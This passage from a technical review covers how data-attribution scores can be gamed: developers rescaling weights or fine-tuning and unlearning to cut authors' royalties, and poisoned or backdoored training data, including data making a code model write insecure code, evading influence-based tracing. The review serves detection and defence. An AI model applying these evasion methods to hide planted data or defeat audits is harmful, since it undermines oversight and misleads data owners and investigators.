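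The attack also has to work on test examples that the developer hasn't seen, since payment usually depends on outputs that users request later. When Yadav and colleagues recalculated the scores with a different half of the test images, the targets fell in the ranking. The attack still worked better as $k$ grew, because a target could fall and remain in the top $k$. Under payment rules with a $k$ of 100 or 1,000, a target can fall many places and still qualify.

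Attacks on up to 100 targets at once had the highest success rates when there were more targets than places in the top $k$. (The paper defines success as the fraction of targets that reach the top $k$, but 100 targets can't fit into ten places, so these rates are probably the fraction of places filled.) A seller with 100 images doesn't care which of them earn money, which makes the developer's job easier.

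### Examples that no model can favor

Even with no limit on lost accuracy, the attack failed for 6% to 15% of the targets. Yadav and colleagues prove that some failures are unavoidable. For logistic regression and any $k$, there is a training set, a test set and a target such that no choice of parameters puts the target in the top $k$.

The proof constructs a training set and a test set. Let $e_1$ be the input with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. The test set contains only $e_1$ with the label +1. The training set contains an exact copy of this test example, a second example with input $-e_1$ and label +1, and other examples that each use a different position. Logistic regression without a constant term treats $-e_1$ labeled +1 exactly like $e_1$ labeled −1, so the second example is in effect a mislabeled copy of the test example.

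Only the first parameter affects the prediction for $e_1$, and no other training example involves it. Fitting the correct copy always raises this parameter, and fitting the mislabeled copy always lowers it, whatever its current value. If high scores mean helpful data, the correct copy therefore has a positive score in every possible model and the mislabeled copy a negative one. Adding correct copies until there are $k$ of them shuts the mislabeled one out of the top $k$ permanently. (With Yadav and colleagues' sign convention, it is the correct copy that can't rise.)

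This limits manipulation only weakly. The theorem shows that such examples exist, not that they are common, and the search may just have got stuck on the targets that failed in the experiments. The proof also requires an example that affects the test set in the same direction in every possible model, but most real data helps with some outputs and hurts with others, and in a deep network the features change with the parameters.

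### Multiplying the weights by a constant

In Yadav and colleagues' second attack, the developer trains a logistic regression honestly and then multiplies all its parameters by a positive constant $\lambda$. The attack doesn't target any particular example and needs no optimization. The model predicts one class if $\theta^\top x$ is positive and the other if it is negative. Multiplying by $\lambda$ doesn't change the sign, so every predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same.

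The scores change because the model's confidence changes. In logistic regression, the size of an example's training gradient depends on $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Take two correctly classified examples for which $\theta^\top x$ has the correct sign and magnitudes of 1 and 3. Their values of $1-p$ are 0.27 and 0.05, a ratio of about 6. Multiplying $\theta$ by $\lambda=3$ raises the ratio to nearly 400, and multiplying it by $\lambda=0.1$ lowers the ratio to 1.1. A large $\lambda$ therefore concentrates influence on the examples that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, while a small $\lambda$ spreads influence more evenly.

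The attack targets a method by Peizhao Li and Hongfu Liu for making models fairer. The method trains a base model, calculates each training example's influence on that model's fairness and loss, and looks for the smallest reweighting of the data that should close the fairness gap without raising the loss. It then trains a new downstream model on the reweighted data.

Fairness here means demographic parity, and the gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Yadav and colleagues used three standard datasets: Adult, which predicts whether people earn at least 50,000 dollars a year; COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will be rearrested; and German Credit. On all three, the downstream model was less fair than without the attack, by up to 16 percentage points, while its accuracy stayed similar. The gap didn't grow steadily with $\lambda$, but an attacker can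 try many values and use one that works.

The manipulated base model looks unchanged to someone who sees only its predicted classes, but its probabilities are different. With $\lambda = 10$, a prediction that the honest model makes with 73% confidence is made with 99.995% confidence. An auditor who can see the probabilities and checks how often predictions at a given confidence are correct would probably notice the change.

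Both attacks are almost certainly score distortion, although Yadav and colleagues didn't test this by retraining without the affected examples. Neither attack changes what the data contributed to the honest model. The influence function assumes that the parameters minimize the training loss, and both attacks move them away from that minimum.

### Fine-tuning on paid text and unlearning free text

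In the first of these attacks, the developer knows how the scores work and optimizes against them. Keating and colleagues (November 2026) instead assume that an independent attributor computes the scores and that the developer knows neither the attribution method nor any scores. The developer can use five of the twenty books in the training data for free and has to pay for the other fifteen under the top-$k$ rule.

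The milder attack is to fine-tune, meaning to train the finished model further, on the fifteen authors' books. The stronger one also makes the model unlearn the five free books. Write $D_A$ for the authors' data and $D_{\text{free}}$ for the free data. The developer then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_A}\big[L(z;\theta')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{free}}}\big[L(z;\theta')\big]$$

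The first term makes the model better at predicting the authors' text, and the second makes it worse at predicting the free text. The second term would wreck the model if unchecked, so Keating and colleagues cap the length of its gradient at each step. Setting the cap to zero turns unlearning off.

One would expect a model that has trained more on the authors' books, and has been pushed away from the others, to owe the authors more. The attribution methods gave them less:

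| Post-training | Next-character accuracy on authors' text | Judge names the right book | Authors' share of each dollar, TRAK | Authors' share of each dollar, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | 72 cents | 72 cents |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.5% | 82.4% | 65 cents | 67 cents |
| With weak unlearning (cap of 0.01) | 58.0% | 79.2% | 47 cents | 61 cents |
| With stronger unlearning (cap of 0.1) | 48.4% | 82.1% | 26 cents | 60 cents |

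These figures are averages over five ways of dividing the books into free and paid. Keating and colleagues give the largest drop as 62.5%, although a drop from 72 cents to 26 is 64%. Individual authors can do much worse than the average. With stronger unlearning, the worst-hit author's share under TRAK fell from 13 cents to 1.

In a separate demonstration, they trained a model on two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, and used the attack to move credit to Shakespeare. The model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10.

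### Why learning a text can lower its score

Keating and colleagues' explanation is that an example's training gradient gets shorter as the model learns the example and longer as the model forgets it. Methods that compare gradients then give more credit to text that the model has learned less well. In *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), this effect appears in the factor $1-p$, which comes from the standard formula for leaving an example out of a logistic regression.

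Suppose the model gives the correct next character a probability of 0.6 in both an author's passage and a free one, so the factor is 0.4 for each. Fine-tuning raises the probability for the author's passage to 0.9, and unlearning lowers the probability for the free passage to 0.3. The factors are now 0.1 and 0.7, which gives the free passage a sevenfold advantage even though the model relies on it less than before.

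In this manipulation, the developer makes the authors' data unsurprising to the model, the opposite of the Outlier Attack, in which a provider makes its own data surprising. The same effect may also explain why giving a target extra weight worked so badly for Yadav and colleagues, because the model learns the target thoroughly and the target's gradient shrinks.

In an honestly trained model, a long gradient often indicates a large contribution. When the training loss is at its minimum, the pulls of the examples' gradients balance, and if an example still pulls hard, the model would often predict it much worse had it not been trained on it. Post-training upsets that balance. Suppose a model is a single number fitted to two examples, an author's 0 and a free 10. Honest training gives 5, and each example pulls on the model with a strength of 5. If the developer then moves the model to 2, closer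 to the author's number, the author's pull falls to 2 and the free example's rises to 8.

The free example's larger pull measures how much the model would change if it trained on that example again, not how much the example has already changed it. (With one parameter, the two examples pull in opposite directions. In a network with millions of parameters, a free passage can pull partly in a direction that helps with the output, so a longer gradient also means a higher score.) By the same logic, a gradient-based method can give a high score to a book the model never trained on.

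Other work supports the idea that training examples with long gradients get too much credit. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) found that the error of influence functions grew in proportion to gradient length in a logistic regression. In its experiments on tracing private information in language models, the methods kept returning training examples that contained tokens with long gradients, but retraining without such an example sometimes changed the model very little or not at all.

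If length were the only explanation, the attack would barely affect scores that correct for length, such as those in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

The LoGra results partly fit this. Raising the cap on unlearning from 0.01 to 0.1 cost the authors another 21 cents under TRAK but only 1 cent under LoGra. LoGra's inventors recommend a length correction, but Keating and colleagues don't say whether they applied it, and they didn't test a score that ignores length entirely.

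### How much of the authors' value the model keeps

A developer can always pay authors less by using their work less, so the result is interesting only if the model still benefits as much from their books as before. Keating and colleagues measure this in two ways and get conflicting answers.

The first measure is how often the model correctly predicts the next character in passages of the authors' books that it hasn't trained on. With stronger unlearning, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. Even fine-tuning on the authors' own text lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

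For the second measure, the model continued passages from the books, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked which of the twenty books each continuation sounded like. GPT-4o was right 67.4% of the time before the attack and 82.1% after. The paper concludes from this that the developer gets relatively more value from the authors while paying them less.

That conclusion depends on what the judge measures. Its instructions contain only the twenty titles, so it has to rely on prior knowledge to recognize a book. A continuation that mentions Ahab and a whale is easy to identify as *Moby-Dick*, even if it is badly written. Overfitting could raise this score, because a book is easier to recognize when the model repeats memorized phrases from it. Such a model would also be an unattractive product for a company worried about copyright.

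Next-character accuracy is a better guide than the judge's score to whether the model is still useful, because it tests the model on new text. By this measure, the attack makes the model much less useful. The judge's score does show that the model still writes recognizably like the authors' books, which undermines the idea that the authors' pay fell because the model had stopped using their work. But the improvement in that score came entirely from fine-tuning, which by itself cut the authors' TRAK share by only 9%. Adding unlearning produced most of the savings without raising the score further.

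Keating and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the authors' works, so nobody knows how the attack changed the authors' removal effect. That effect probably didn't fall by anywhere near 60%. A model trained only on the five free books, and then made to unlearn them, would be nearly useless, so by that comparison the authors contribute almost everything. This conclusion depends on whether the comparison model also goes through unlearning, and it would be strange to make a model unlearn its only training data.

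The free books are easier to judge because Keating and colleagues also trained a model on the authors' books alone, which is the model needed to measure the effect of removing the free books. However, they report only how the attribution methods divided the money for that model. If its predictions were close to the attacked model's, that would be good evidence that the free books received 74 cents of each dollar while contributing very little to the model.

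The study is a preliminary workshop paper. It uses a version of NanoGPT with about 11 million parameters and only twenty books in English. The paper has no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller effects, such as the 9% and 7% drops from fine-tuning alone, are more than the usual variation between training runs. Keating and colleagues say that tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters are coming.

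### Whether the developer would profit

A payment scheme is incentive-compatible for the developer if the developer can't do better by training its model in a way that defeats the purpose of the scheme. Keating and colleagues argue that attribution-based payment fails this test even when everyone follows the rules. They describe a developer that wants to maximize

$$V - \beta P$$

where $V$ is the value it gets from the authors' data, $P$ is what it pays them, and $\beta$ is how heavily it weighs the payments. An attack is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs in lost value.

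Suppose the pool for paying authors is 10% of the developer's revenue. Stronger unlearning moves 46 cents of each dollar in the pool from the authors back to the developer under TRAK, which saves the developer 4.6% of revenue. Under LoGra, it moves 12 cents, or 1.2% of revenue. But the model also loses more than a quarter of its correct predictions, which would very likely reduce revenue by at least 5%, more than the developer saves. Fine-tuning alone saves 0.7% of revenue under TRAK. A developer that wanted to fine-tune anyway would benefit from this saving, so authors could lose money without anyone intending it.

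The paper also argues that a developer could plausibly deny its motives, because fine-tuning and unlearning are both ordinary operations. This is true of fine-tuning, but unlearning is harder to explain. Companies normally use it to remove private, dangerous or infringing material, and few would have an innocent reason to make a model forget public-domain novels.

Paying the whole pool to the authors would remove the developer's incentive to promote free books. The developer could still shift money from one author to another, and would have a reason to if it owned a publisher. Paying out the whole pool would also give authors money for outputs that were influenced more by the free books than by their own.

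### What an independent attributor can prevent

A developer that computes its own scores can cheat most simply by making them up. Yadav and colleagues argue that an auditor could catch this by submitting test examples. For each training example, the honest score is the dot product of the test gradient and a fixed vector with one entry per parameter. If the model has $d$ parameters, the auditor can work out this vector from the scores for $d$ well-chosen test examples. The auditor can then check the scores for further test examples against the vector, and scores invented separately for each query would fail the check.

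The check only establishes that the scores are consistent. A developer that multiplied every score of a favored seller by ten would pass, because the values in the list for that seller's data would all be ten times too large and so still consistent with each other. The check also needs more queries for larger models, and running it in full on the Caltech-101 classifier would take more than 400,000.

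A developer that computes Data Shapley values can manipulate payouts without lying, by choosing a favorable definition of the values. Diehl and Wilson found that in a dataset of credit records, changing how the calculation treats very small subsets could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. Searching for the most favorable definition adds little computation for the choices they studied.

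An independent attributor removes these opportunities because it computes the scores itself and can set the definitions in advance. The table compares what the attributor can do about the other attacks.

| Developer's action | What the attributor can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a decoy model for scoring | Refuse any model except the one that produced the output | Confirm which model that was without some form of proof |
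| Lifting a chosen example | Keep the method and test examples secret, or train its own model | Stop the developer from guessing well enough for a large $k$ |
| Multiplying the weights | Check the model's probabilities, or train its own base model | Detect it from predicted classes alone |
| Fine-tuning and unlearning | Choose a method that depends less on gradient length | Control how the developer trains the model it releases |

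An attributor could defeat both of Yadav and colleagues' attacks by training its own model. In the fairness case, the base model is used only to produce scores, so it need not come from the developer. The same is true in a market that prices data in general, and training a linear classifier takes little compute. An attributor with the training data could also check whether the submitted model minimizes its training loss, as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

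None of this helps much against fine-tuning and unlearning. Royalties depend on what influenced the outputs of the model that people use, so the attributor has to score that model, and training of a large language model normally stops well before it reaches a minimum. Keating and colleagues' attributor was independent and free to choose its method, but the authors still lost money. To identify the cause, the attributor would need to know what the developer did after the main training run, which the final parameters alone don't show.

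## Hiding the data behind a harmful behavior

Providers and developers mostly manipulate attribution scores to change payments. Someone who has planted harmful training data instead wants the data to score so low that nobody looks at it.

Tracing starts from a bad output, such as a model classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An investigator removes the training examples with the highest attribution scores for that output and retrains the model. If the mistake remains, the investigator removes the next-highest-scoring examples and retrains again.

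An undeserved high score is the more serious error in a payment scheme, because it takes money from other providers. It matters less in tracing, where the investigator spends a minute reading a harmless example, or the model loses one example out of perhaps 50,000. The more serious error in tracing is scoring a harmful example too low, because the example stays in the training data and the retrained model may behave as badly as before.

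### A planted point with a low score

A regression with one parameter is enough to hide a planted example from the influence function. The model is $y = \theta x$, fitted by least squares to ten points. Eight of them are (1, 0), an honest one is (1, 6) and a planted one is (9, 10). The fitted value is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{6 + 90}{8 + 1 + 81} = \frac{96}{90} \approx 1.07$$

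Without the planted point, $\theta$ would be 6/9, or about 0.67, so the planted point raises it by 0.4. Without the honest point, $\theta$ would be 90/89, so the honest point raises it by only 0.055.

The influence function ranks the honest point above the planted one, even though the planted point has the larger effect, so an investigator reading from the top would see the honest point first. The function estimates each point's effect as $x(y-\theta x)/\sum x^2$, the point's pull on $\theta$ divided by the curvature of the total loss. This gives 4.93/90, or 0.055, for the honest point, which is almost exactly right, and 3.6/90, or 0.04, for the planted point, which is a tenth of the true effect.

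The estimate is wrong because its curvature includes the planted point. That point is so far out that it supplies 81 of the 90 units, so removing it would leave only 9. Dividing 3.6 by 9 gives the correct 0.4. A point's leverage is the share of the curvature it supplies, here 81/90 or 0.9, and dividing the original estimate by $1 - 0.9$ also gives 0.4.

The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins apply this correction to every example. The honest point's score hardly changes because its leverage is 1/90, and the planted point moves to the top. The correction is exact for removing one point from a least-squares fit. For logistic regression it is an approximation, because the curvature depends on the parameters, but it takes very little extra computation.

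If all examples had similar leverage, the influence function would underestimate every effect by about the same factor, so the ranking would still be accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest this is why influence functions often rank examples well even when the estimates are much too small. But in one of their experiments, on photographs of cats and dogs, ordinary influence ranked groups of examples in the wrong order, while the rescaled version stayed accurate.

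They also tried a simple poisoning attack on a logistic regression that distinguishes trucks from automobiles. To make the model misclassify a test image, the attacker adds a copy of it to the training data with the wrong label. The researchers estimated how much removing the planted copy would change the model's output for the image, then retrained without it to check. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, and rescaled influence came much closer. They present the results as a plot and don't report how often an investigator would have found the planted image. They say they don't expect rescaled influence to be a secure general defense against poisoning.

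### Why groups hide their members

One reason for that caution is that attackers rarely plant only one example. Suppose the planter in the regression adds a second copy of (9, 10), so that $\theta$ becomes 186/171, or 1.09. Removing both copies would lower $\theta$ by 0.42, but removing one lowers it by only 0.02, because the other copy keeps the line close to where it was. The honest point's removal effect is 0.03, so each planted copy ranks below it again.

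This time the scores are correct, because rescaled influence gives exactly 0.02 for each copy, as retraining would. But the investigator needs the effect of removing both copies, and adding the two scores gives 0.04, a tenth of the real figure. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate group effects by adding up individual ones, but their proof that this works assumes that different examples push the model in nearly unrelated directions. That assumption fails for copies, which push it in the same direction.

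This can happen even when the planted examples aren't copies of each other. If twenty images all teach a model that a small patch in the corner means "frog", the model can learn the rule from any nineteen of them.

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 20 attack images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the training images by their influence on the corrupted outputs. Only 2 of the 20 ranked in the top 190. A random ranking would put about 0.08 of them there on average, so the influence ranking did far better than chance, but an investigator would still have to find the other 18.

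To see whether a better estimator would help, Lin and colleagues measured removal effects directly. They trained 39 models, each with a different image left out. The omitted images were the ten with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and all the remaining planted images. Many planted images had removal effects close to those of clean ones. In a similar setup with 50 planted images, even leaving out a random half of the training data usually didn't weaken the attack.

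Their own method uses smaller subsets, where a planted example is more likely to appear without the other planted examples. In the regression, a subset with one copy of (9, 10) but not the other shows that copy's full effect. The method trains models on many random subsets and averages what each example adds. If all subset sizes are weighted equally, this average is the Data Shapley value. To save computation, the method assumes that only a few examples matter for any one output.

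With 20 planted images, the method found 58.8% of them, and 95.3% of the images it flagged were planted. When the researchers planted three groups of 20 images, each for a different attack, the method mostly picked out the group behind the output being examined. An outlier detector grouped all three together with many clean images.

The drawback is that the method requires many models. Fine-tuning an existing model on each subset is about 14 times faster than training from scratch, but when 20 images were planted, fine-tuning found less than 1% of them. Using six times as many models raised that to 65%.

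### Correcting for gradient length

Planted examples can also score low because the model has learned them well. An example's training gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. The same effect cost authors money when a developer fine-tuned on their books. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call it a "low-loss penalty" and find it in many influence methods.

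In one experiment, a model learns to separate frogs from a mixed class of airplanes and handwritten zeros. Its training data has 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes and 150 of zeros. When the model classifies a new zero, the training zeros should rank among the most influential examples, but existing methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Dividing out the length of the gradients improved every method, in one case raising a standard measure of ranking quality 25-fold.

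The most effective version, gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, compares gradients at several checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{GAS}(z, v) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L(v;\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters at checkpoint $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size, at that checkpoint. The cosine is 1 if the training example $z$ and the output $v$ push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular, regardless of the gradients' lengths.

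Checkpoints help because early in training the model hasn't yet learned the planted data. If training in the regression starts at $\theta = 0$, the planted point's pull is 90 and the honest point's is 6. By the end, the planted point's pull has shrunk to 3.6 and the honest point's to 4.9.

They also help against groups. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) points out that an example's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the data, so a second copy of (9, 10) doesn't weaken the initial pull of the first.

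Because GAS ignores gradient length, it no longer estimates how large an effect removing an example would have. The regression has only one parameter, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1, and the clean and planted points would get the same score. GAS relies on planted and clean examples moving a large model's parameters in different directions.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on images, text and speech, and report that it often finds every planted example without flagging any clean ones. They also use it to identify which outputs an attacker targeted, because a targeted output tends to have an unusual number of highly influential training examples. An ordinary output has many weak influences and few strong ones.

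### How much clean data goes with it

Other tests of influence scores on planted data have gone much less well. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a new method with TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate Hessian). The new method scores the training data for its influence on the bad output, then alters the image that triggered that output, along with its label, and scores the data again. The scores of planted examples tend to fall sharply, because the altered image no longer triggers the behavior they taught the model. Clean examples show no consistent change.

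The table shows the percentage of planted images that each method found, followed by the percentage of flagged images that were planted. Frequency Trigger and BadNet both mislabel images, but Frequency Trigger also adds a faint pattern, while BadNet adds a small patch. Witches' Brew makes changes too small to see and keeps the correct labels. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and both have 50,000 training images.

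| Dataset and attack | Planted images | EK-FAC | TRAK | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Frequency Trigger | 500 | 100% / 2.9% | 70.6% / 1.4% | 100% / 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 17.4% / 0.8% | 49.8% / 1.0% | 19.4% / 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 500 | 67.1% / 2.8% | 93.6% / 1.9% | 99.1% / 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Frequency Trigger | 125 | 96.8% / 0.9% | 96.8% / 0.5% | 100% / 2.9% |
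| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 47.2% / 0.4% | 48.0% / 0.2% | 62.4% / 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 350 | 70.0% / 3.2% | 100% / 1.4% | 96.9% / 37.3% |

The percentage found means little without the precision. TRAK found all 350 planted images in the last row, but at a precision of 1.4% it must have flagged about 25,000 images, half the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew, 1% of all images and 1% of the images TRAK flagged were planted, so TRAK did no better than picking at random. Δ-Influence flagged far fewer clean images, but in every row most of the images it flagged were clean.

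Even so, retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for EK-FAC. Test accuracy barely fell with Δ-Influence.

This includes the CIFAR-10 case in which Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the planted images. When Li and colleagues removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still worked every time, so a small share of the planted images caused nearly all of the harm. To stop Frequency Trigger, however, an investigator has to find almost every planted image. An investigator therefore can't tell from the detection rate alone whether tracing has worked, and has to retrain and test the model.

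The data behind a harmful behavior is easier to find when more bad outputs are known. On a set of larger photographs with BadNet, the precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49% to 67% when it used ten known bad outputs instead of one.

### Tracing harm to a data owner

An investigator can look for the source of a harmful behavior by making the model unlearn some data and checking whether the bad output goes away. Poison Forensics, which Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with clusters of similar examples. If unlearning a cluster has no effect on the bad output, the method rules out that cluster and continues with the rest. When several organizations train a model without revealing their data, the investigator wants to know which owner supplied the harmful examples. A later method called Camel unlearns one owner's data at a time.

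Data owners can hide one another's influence, just as individual examples can. If two owners hold the same planted data, unlearning only one owner's contribution leaves the behavior in place. Rose and colleagues therefore built UTrace on GAS scores. It scores each owner by averaging the scores of its highest-scoring examples, typically the top 32, so that thousands of clean examples don't dilute the effect of a few planted ones.

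They tested it with ten owners, one to four of them malicious, and set the accusation threshold so that innocent owners would rarely be accused. The table gives the percentage of malicious owners accused in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The Subpopulation attack mislabels one kind of image, and Sleeper Agent plants a trigger using correctly labeled images.

| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four |
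|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Spreading the planted data over more owners helped the attacker against both methods, and UTrace did worse than unlearning on Sleeper Agent. But the threshold makes the results look worse than the rankings do. With four malicious owners and Witches' Brew, no owner met UTrace's threshold for an accusation, yet the owner it ranked first was malicious in every trial. That ranking would have given an investigator a good lead.

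### Unsafe code from a language model

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) traces insecure code written by a language model to the training files responsible for it. Its system, CodeTracer, gives the insecure code to another language model, GPT-4.1 by default, which describes what makes it unsafe. A search model then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each one is unsafe in the same way. CodeTracer doesn't use influence scores, because companies that train large models rarely keep the gradients those scores require.

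The researchers fine-tuned a code-completion model on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 planted ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, while Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. Most of the other methods were built for different jobs, such as finding the passage in a prompt that led to an answer, so their poor results are not very informative. Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. Each investigation cost about 33 cents.

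In one of these settings, CodeTracer also flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. The paper rounds this to a false positive rate of 0.00, but since there were only 20 planted files, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean.

Some such errors are hard to avoid, because honest programmers also write insecure code and CodeTracer compares only the contents of files, not their effect on the model. The advantage of comparing contents is that an attacker gains nothing by manipulating gradients.

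### Attackers who know the method

The argument for tracing is that a small amount of planted data must influence the model strongly for the attack to work, and tracing is designed to find strong influence. Several studies have tested this against attackers who know the method, with mixed results.

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still worked against an attacker who optimized the planted data to evade it. Gao, Quan and colleagues tested CodeTracer against two attacks by someone with full knowledge of it, and it still found the planted files. Rose and colleagues designed attacks against the unlearning method. In the most damaging one, that method flagged fewer than 2% of the malicious owners, while their own method, UTrace, flagged at least 90%. However, they didn't design that attack to evade UTrace, and they leave attacks that do so to future work. The main experiments with Δ-Influence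 don't include an attacker who knows how it works.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence that attackers struggle to stay both hidden and effective. Its method, FLForensics, traces attacks on federated learning back to the malicious participants, and was tested against many attack variations that might evade it. Whenever the attack still worked on more than half of its targets, the method missed at most 10% of the malicious participants. The variations that hid 30% or more of them worked at most 20% of the time. This is a real setback for the attacker, but a hidden trigger that works one time in five could still do serious harm if the attacker can keep trying.

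*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a related filter with clearer failures, removes suspicious image-text pairs before training, without waiting for a bad output. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. But it failed against some attacks designed with knowledge of it, and it removed data from collections with nothing planted in them. Apparently, a given detector can't always identify data that strongly influences the model, and none of these experiments offers a guarantee like the certified intervals that some methods put around scores.

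### Blaming an innocent provider

False positives matter little when an investigator is only deleting data, but if a high score leads to an accusation, Rose and colleagues warn that innocent owners could face legal consequences.

In one attack from Jia and colleagues' experiments, malicious participants label unripe bananas as cucumbers. An honest participant with many pictures of cucumbers also makes the model more likely to predict "cucumber", so it gets a high influence score for the misclassified banana and looks like an attacker by score alone.

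FLForensics also scores each participant on an unrelated input, which can be random noise, paired with the same label. The honest participant pushes the model toward "cucumber" for almost any input, so both of its scores are high. A malicious participant scores high mainly on the targeted input. The paper proves that the scores separate the two groups, but its definition of an attack already assumes most of this difference, so the experiments are better evidence.

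In most of those experiments, 20 of 100 participants were malicious. Versions of Poison Forensics and GAS adapted to joint training each accused at least 10% of the honest participants in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the worst case, the GAS version accused 33 of 80 honest participants and missed 19 of the 20 malicious ones. FLForensics never accused more than 4% of the honest participants. Jia and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, and versions built for joint training from the start might do better. But a version of FLForensics without the second score also typically accused at least 10% of the honest participants, so poor adaptation isn't the only problem.

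Someone could also frame a data provider by reporting a fabricated bad output. Rose and colleagues assume that reports are honest, but they note that a malicious user could try to incriminate a data owner, and they suggest cryptographic safeguards. Gao, Quan and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in CodeTracer and recommend that a person review the reports. Reviewing the accused provider's data is harder in private joint training, where the investigator isn't allowed to see it.

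## What can be guaranteed against manipulation

The tracing methods withstood many of the attacks researchers tried, but someone may still find one that works. A certificate would rule that out by proving that no manipulation within a stated limit can move a score outside a stated range.

A certified attribution interval contains every score an example would get under training distributions within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed one. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If someone changes 100 of 10,000 examples and moves each by 2 units, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.02.

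Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate such intervals for convex models and for TRAK scores on a neural network.

### Intervals for convex models

In a convex model such as logistic regression, the best parameters shift smoothly as the data changes. Li and colleagues ask how the influence of a training example $z$ on an output $v$ changes when a little of the training weight moves to some other point $x$. The answer is the sensitivity kernel

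$$S(x) = u^\top (H_x - H)\,a \;+\; b^\top H_v\, a \;+\; u^\top H_z\, b$$

where $u$, $a$ and $b$ are the loss gradients of $v$, $z$ and $x$, each multiplied by the inverse Hessian, and $H_x$, $H_v$ and $H_z$ are the Hessians of the loss on those single examples. The first term is there because $x$ changes the curvature of the loss. The other two are there because training on $x$ moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of $v$ and $z$. Earlier work left those two out, which made the error proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$.

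The interval is then

$$\mathcal{I}(z,v) \;\pm\; \varepsilon L_S + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where $L_S$ is the fastest rate at which $S$ changes per unit of distance.

The earlier model averages nine 0s and one provider's 1, so the mean is 0.1. The provider's score, before dividing by ten, is the distance from its 1 to the mean, or 0.9. Moving the data by an average of $\varepsilon$ moves the mean by at most $\varepsilon$, so the interval is $0.9 \pm \varepsilon$. If another party changes a 0 to a 4, the Wasserstein distance is 4/10, or 0.4, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 1.3. The mean rises to 0.5, so the provider's score falls to 0.5, the lower end of the interval.

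### Intervals for deep networks

A deep network's loss has many minima, and a small change in the data can send training to a different one, so this derivation fails. Li and colleagues therefore use TRAK, which treats the trained network as linear. In their version the score is

$$\tau(z,v) = \phi(z)^\top C^{-1} \phi(v)$$

where $\phi$ is an example's loss gradient and $C$ is the feature covariance, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training data with a constant of 0.0001 added along the diagonal.

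The trouble comes from $C^{-1}$, which divides by the variance of the gradients in each direction. Suppose the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. Shifting a gradient by 0.01 in the first direction changes the score by 0.01 times the output's component in that direction, while the same shift in the second direction changes it by 100 times the output's component there. A worst-case bound based on Euclidean distance has to allow for the second shift, even though the gradients of real data hardly vary in that direction.

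Li and colleagues found that this amplified the bound by a factor of 10,000 on an image network, and the resulting intervals were useless. (The factor is one divided by the constant of 0.0001, so it partly reflects their choice of constant.)

Their solution is to measure distance with the same covariance:

$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)^\top C^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)}$$

This amounts to counting in standard deviations. The first shift still has a length of 0.01, but the second now has a length of 1, so a small $\varepsilon$ no longer allows it. The score's sensitivity is then at most

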